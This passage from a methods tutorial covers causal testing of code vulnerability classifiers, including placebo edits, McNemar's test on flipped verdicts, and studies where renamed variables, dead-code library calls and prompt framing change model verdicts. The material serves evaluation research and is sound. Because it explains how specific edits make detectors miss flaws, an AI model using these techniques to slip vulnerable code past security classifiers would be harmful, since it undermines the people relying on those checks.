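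A placebo edit has the same side effects as the real edit but doesn't add the concept. For the cast, it could be `int parts = +(in.nextInt());`, which adds a plus sign and two brackets in the same place without changing the code's behaviour. Tokenisers differ, so one should count the added tokens with the classifier's own tokeniser. If the cast and the placebo change the same verdicts, the classifier is probably responding to the extra length or the odd style.

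Placebos are also useful for concepts that should affect the verdict. Suppose we want to know whether a classifier recognises a zero check. This edit inserts a check of the wrong variable:

```java
static int share(Scanner in, int total) {
    int parts = in.nextInt();
    if (total == 0) {
        return 0;
    }
    return total / parts;
}
```

The method still divides by zero whenever `parts` is 0 and `total` is not. It differs from the repaired method in only one variable name, so length can't explain a difference in their scores. If both edits lower the score equally, the classifier responds to the presence of a comparison with zero, not to whether the comparison protects the division.

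### Counting the verdicts that flip

Suppose someone adds a redundant cast to 200 methods and gets these verdicts:

| | Flagged with the cast | Not flagged with the cast |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the cast | 76 | 4 |
| Not flagged without the cast | 14 | 106 |

Of the 200 methods, 14 flip to "vulnerable" and 4 flip to "safe". The net effect is (14 − 4) / 200 = 0.05, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.09.

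McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance could be due to chance, using only the 18 methods that flipped. If the cast had no tendency in either direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least 14 heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 / 262,144, or 0.015. Doubling it to allow for an imbalance in either direction gives an exact *p*-value of about 0.03.

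Comparing each method with its own edited version makes it possible to detect such a small effect. The classifier flagged 80 of the 200 methods before the edit and 90 after it. A test that treats these as two separate samples gives a *p*-value of about 0.31, because it includes the variation between methods that pairing removes.

The same test can compare the cast with a placebo. Suppose the placebo flips 12 of the 200 methods to "vulnerable" and 5 to "safe", a net effect of 0.035 with a *p*-value of 0.14. The cast's *p*-value is below 0.05 and the placebo's is not, but that doesn't show that their effects differ. Testing for a difference requires comparing the version with the cast directly to the version with the placebo. If the classifier flags 7 methods only with the cast and 4 only with the placebo, the *p*-value is 0.55, so there is no good evidence that adding a cast has more effect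 than adding any other three tokens.

McNemar's test assumes that the methods are independent, so one should first remove or group copies and methods from the same template. Randomness in a language model's answers is less of a problem. If the cast has no effect, random flips are equally likely in both directions, so the test stays valid but is less sensitive.

One should count the flips separately for vulnerable and safe methods, as with changes in F1. If the classifier provides logits, the average change in the logit is also worth reporting because it can show an effect too small to flip any decision.

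### Names and library calls in vulnerability classifiers

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, edited the test functions of Devign and BigVul in two ways and kept the code's behaviour the same. In the first edit, they renamed variables. Vulnerable functions received names that are common in safe training functions and absent from vulnerable ones, and safe functions received the reverse. In the second edit, they chose library calls in a similar way and inserted them in blocks that never run, five calls at each of five places. As placebos, they used random names and random dead code. The table gives F1 scores, using the five most common names for the first edit:

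| Classifier and dataset | Original | Random names | Names from the opposite class | Random dead code | Calls from the opposite class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| CodeBERT, BigVul | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| UniXcoder, BigVul | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
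| GraphCodeBERT, BigVul | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The random edits had little effect, so the mere presence of unfamiliar names and dead code doesn't explain the losses. The classifiers had learned to associate particular names and calls with a label. In one case, CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 0.95 probability of being vulnerable. After Rahman and colleagues renamed the function's three variables, the probability fell to 0.23, although the leak was still there.

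Changing names in the code had a clear effect, but these names were chosen to hurt the classifiers' performance. Someone who tested only random renaming would have found almost no effect on Devign and might have concluded that names don't matter. "Has different variable names" and "has names typical of safe functions" are different concepts, and only the second had a large effect. We also can't tell from the F1 scores how many more flaws the classifiers missed and how many false alarms they added.

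Rahman and colleagues then tried to remove the reliance with the backdoor adjustment. They trained a classifier on two inputs, a function's usual activations and a second set meant to represent its names and calls. To classify a new function, they kept its own activations, took the second input from 40 random training functions in turn, and averaged the predictions. With the best settings, F1 on the unedited functions rose by 0.02 to 0.05. For UniXcoder on Devign with inserted calls, F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.57. On BigVul with inserted calls, no classifier's F1 exceeded 0.14, so most of the reliance on calls remained.

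Two studies used edits that rearrange the logic. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applied four such edits to every test function, including negating a condition and reversing a comparison, without changing the function's behaviour. Most of the models performed worse, by varying amounts. *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested its own detector, which is based on a language model, on code with four kinds of edit. On PrimeVul, precision fell and recall rose, which means the detector found more flaws but also raised more false alarms. None of these edits isolates a single concept. For example, reversing a comparison changes both the operator and the order of its two sides. The results therefore show that a verdict depends on how the code is written, but they don't identify which property of the code is responsible.

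### When a language model makes the edits

Edits that should change the correct label are hard to write with a program, so *VISION* used the language model GPT-4o-mini to make them. It took functions from PrimeVul that were labeled for improper input validation (CWE-20) and had the model change each one as little as possible to reverse its label. Training a graph network on the original and edited versions together raised its accuracy from 51.8% to 97.8%. The network classified both versions correctly in 95.8% of pairs, up from 4.5%.

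The composition of the dataset suggests another explanation. The language model wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions, while 13,349 of the 13,778 safe functions were originals. A network that detected only the language model's writing, and nothing about input validation, would classify 96.9% of the functions correctly, and both versions correctly in 96.9% of the pairs. If the test functions have the same composition as the whole dataset, these figures are very close to the reported ones. The language model's writing could be easy to detect. In one published example, the edit adds a parameter named `user_input`.

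To separate the two explanations, the language model could rewrite safe functions without adding a flaw. A network that had learned to detect missing validation should still call them safe. The same control is needed when a language model adds or removes a concept for a test, because the model may also change names or style.

### Causal studies of models that predict code

Other researchers have applied causal methods to models that predict or complete code. The same methods can be used to study vulnerability verdicts, though the results don't transfer directly.

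Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, tested whether bugs in Java code make it harder for a network to predict the next token. They compared buggy methods with fixed ones, using a collection of 64,722 methods, and measured cross-entropy, which is higher when the network predicts a method's tokens less well. They conclude that the bugs themselves don't appear to affect the predictions. After they adjusted for confounders such as the number of tokens, the average effects were only −0.0003 for a recurrent network and −0.0002 for a small transformer. The association looked strong before this adjustment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the outcomes for buggy and fixed code was 0.73 for the recurrent network and 0.67 for the transformer.

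To check the estimates, Palacio and colleagues added a random confounder, simulated an unrecorded one, left out part of the data, and replaced the labels "buggy" and "fixed" with a random placebo. The placebo's effect was near zero, as it should be, but this is a weak check here because the real estimate was also near zero. The checks were more useful for comments. Removing comments was strongly associated with how well the networks predicted some types of token. The adjusted effects were close to zero, but those estimates changed when the data or assumptions did, so the researchers drew no causal conclusion about comments.

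There are two reasons for caution about the result on bugs. The distance and the adjusted effect are different quantities, so the drop from 0.67 to −0.0002 doesn't measure how much of the association was confounding. More importantly, fixing a bug usually changes a method's length, so length is partly a consequence of the fix. Adjusting for length therefore removes part of the effect, which the second condition of the backdoor adjustment is meant to prevent. A user of a vulnerability classifier may want the total effect of a fix, including the extra lines, while a researcher may want to know what the zero check contributes beyond its length. The researcher can measure that without any adjustment by comparing the fix with a placebo of equal length.

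In the same study, Palacio and colleagues hid all tokens of one grammatical type in Python functions and had a version of CodeBERT fill them in. As a control, they hid about as many random tokens. Hiding random tokens affected the predictions more than hiding grammatical types did, and they take this as a sign that such models don't fully capture the structure of code.

Hooda and colleagues worked with edits instead of adjustment. They gave ten language models the beginning of a Python function, once in its original form and once edited, and ran the completed programs against test cases. All the edits kept the behaviour the same. They renamed variables, negated a condition and swapped its two branches, exchanged independent statements, or gave a variable a new name from its second definition on. Their measure, the average mutation effect, is the share of tasks in which the edit changes whether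 the completion passes:

AME = E[ |*A*(edited) − *A*(original)| ]

*A* is 1 if the completed program passes all its tests and 0 if not. Exchanging independent statements had the smallest effects, from 5% to 13%. Random variable names changed the result in 12% to 29% of tasks, and swapping branches changed it in 16% to 33%. The largest effect was 34%, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters when a variable was renamed partway through.

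The absolute value counts changes in both directions, so in the example with 200 methods it would be 18 / 200 = 0.09, while the net effect was 0.05. It is useful for testing whether a model is stable, but it can't show the direction of a concept's effect. A model that answers partly at random also gets a positive value even if the edit does nothing. Hooda and colleagues reduced this randomness by setting the models to always give their most probable answer. They also left out tasks that a model failed in both versions, which raises the percentages.

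The direction of the edit also mattered. In the training data of StarCoder, one of the models, `>` occurs 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the share of correct programs by 16.9%, but the reverse replacement lowered it by only 1.5%. Adding and removing a concept can therefore have very different effect sizes, which need to be reported separately.

In August 2026, Khan and colleagues, part of the group that did the study of buggy code, extended its approach to tools that look for misused cryptography. They collected 57 assumptions from 20 papers on such tools and tested one, that reporting alerts from third-party libraries lowers precision. They used 57,038 manually checked alerts from four tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL. Whether the assumption held, and how large the effect was, depended on the tool and the family of libraries. The effect of casts could also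 vary between projects. An average effect of 0.05 might come from an effect of 0.20 in one project and almost none in all the others.

### Closed models and the limits of outputs

TCAV, erasure and steering all need a network's activations, and TCAV also needs its gradients. A test with edited code needs only the classifier's decisions, so anyone who can submit code to a closed model can do it. Each edit to each method requires one extra run of the classifier.

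When testing a language model, the prompt has to stay the same while the code changes, because the prompt can also change the verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models, three of them proprietary, the same code with different surrounding text. The text named a senior or a junior author, described the task as confirming safety or finding threats, or reported an earlier verdict of "safe" or "vulnerable". They used two wordings for each factor so that a result would not depend on a single phrase. On average, the task description shifted the verdicts by 33.2%, the earlier verdict by 23.5% and the author by 18.4%.

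These shifts are causal effects in the same sense as the effect of a cast, because only one thing changed. Alarming text made the models flag more of both the vulnerable and the safe code, by nearly the same amount, so precision hardly changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without naming the actual flaw, so a switch to the correct verdict after a code edit is weak evidence that the model understood the edit. Some models reacted to the author or the earlier verdict in the opposite direction from the rest, and averaging across models can then hide effects that are large in each one.

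Outputs alone don't show where in the network an effect arises. If a redundant cast flips a verdict, the network may have a specific representation of casts, or the cast's three tokens may have changed how it processes the rest of the line. Distinguishing these explanations requires access to the network's internals. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) set selected neurons to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random neurons. For an open model, the original and edited versions of a method can also serve as source and target for activation patching.
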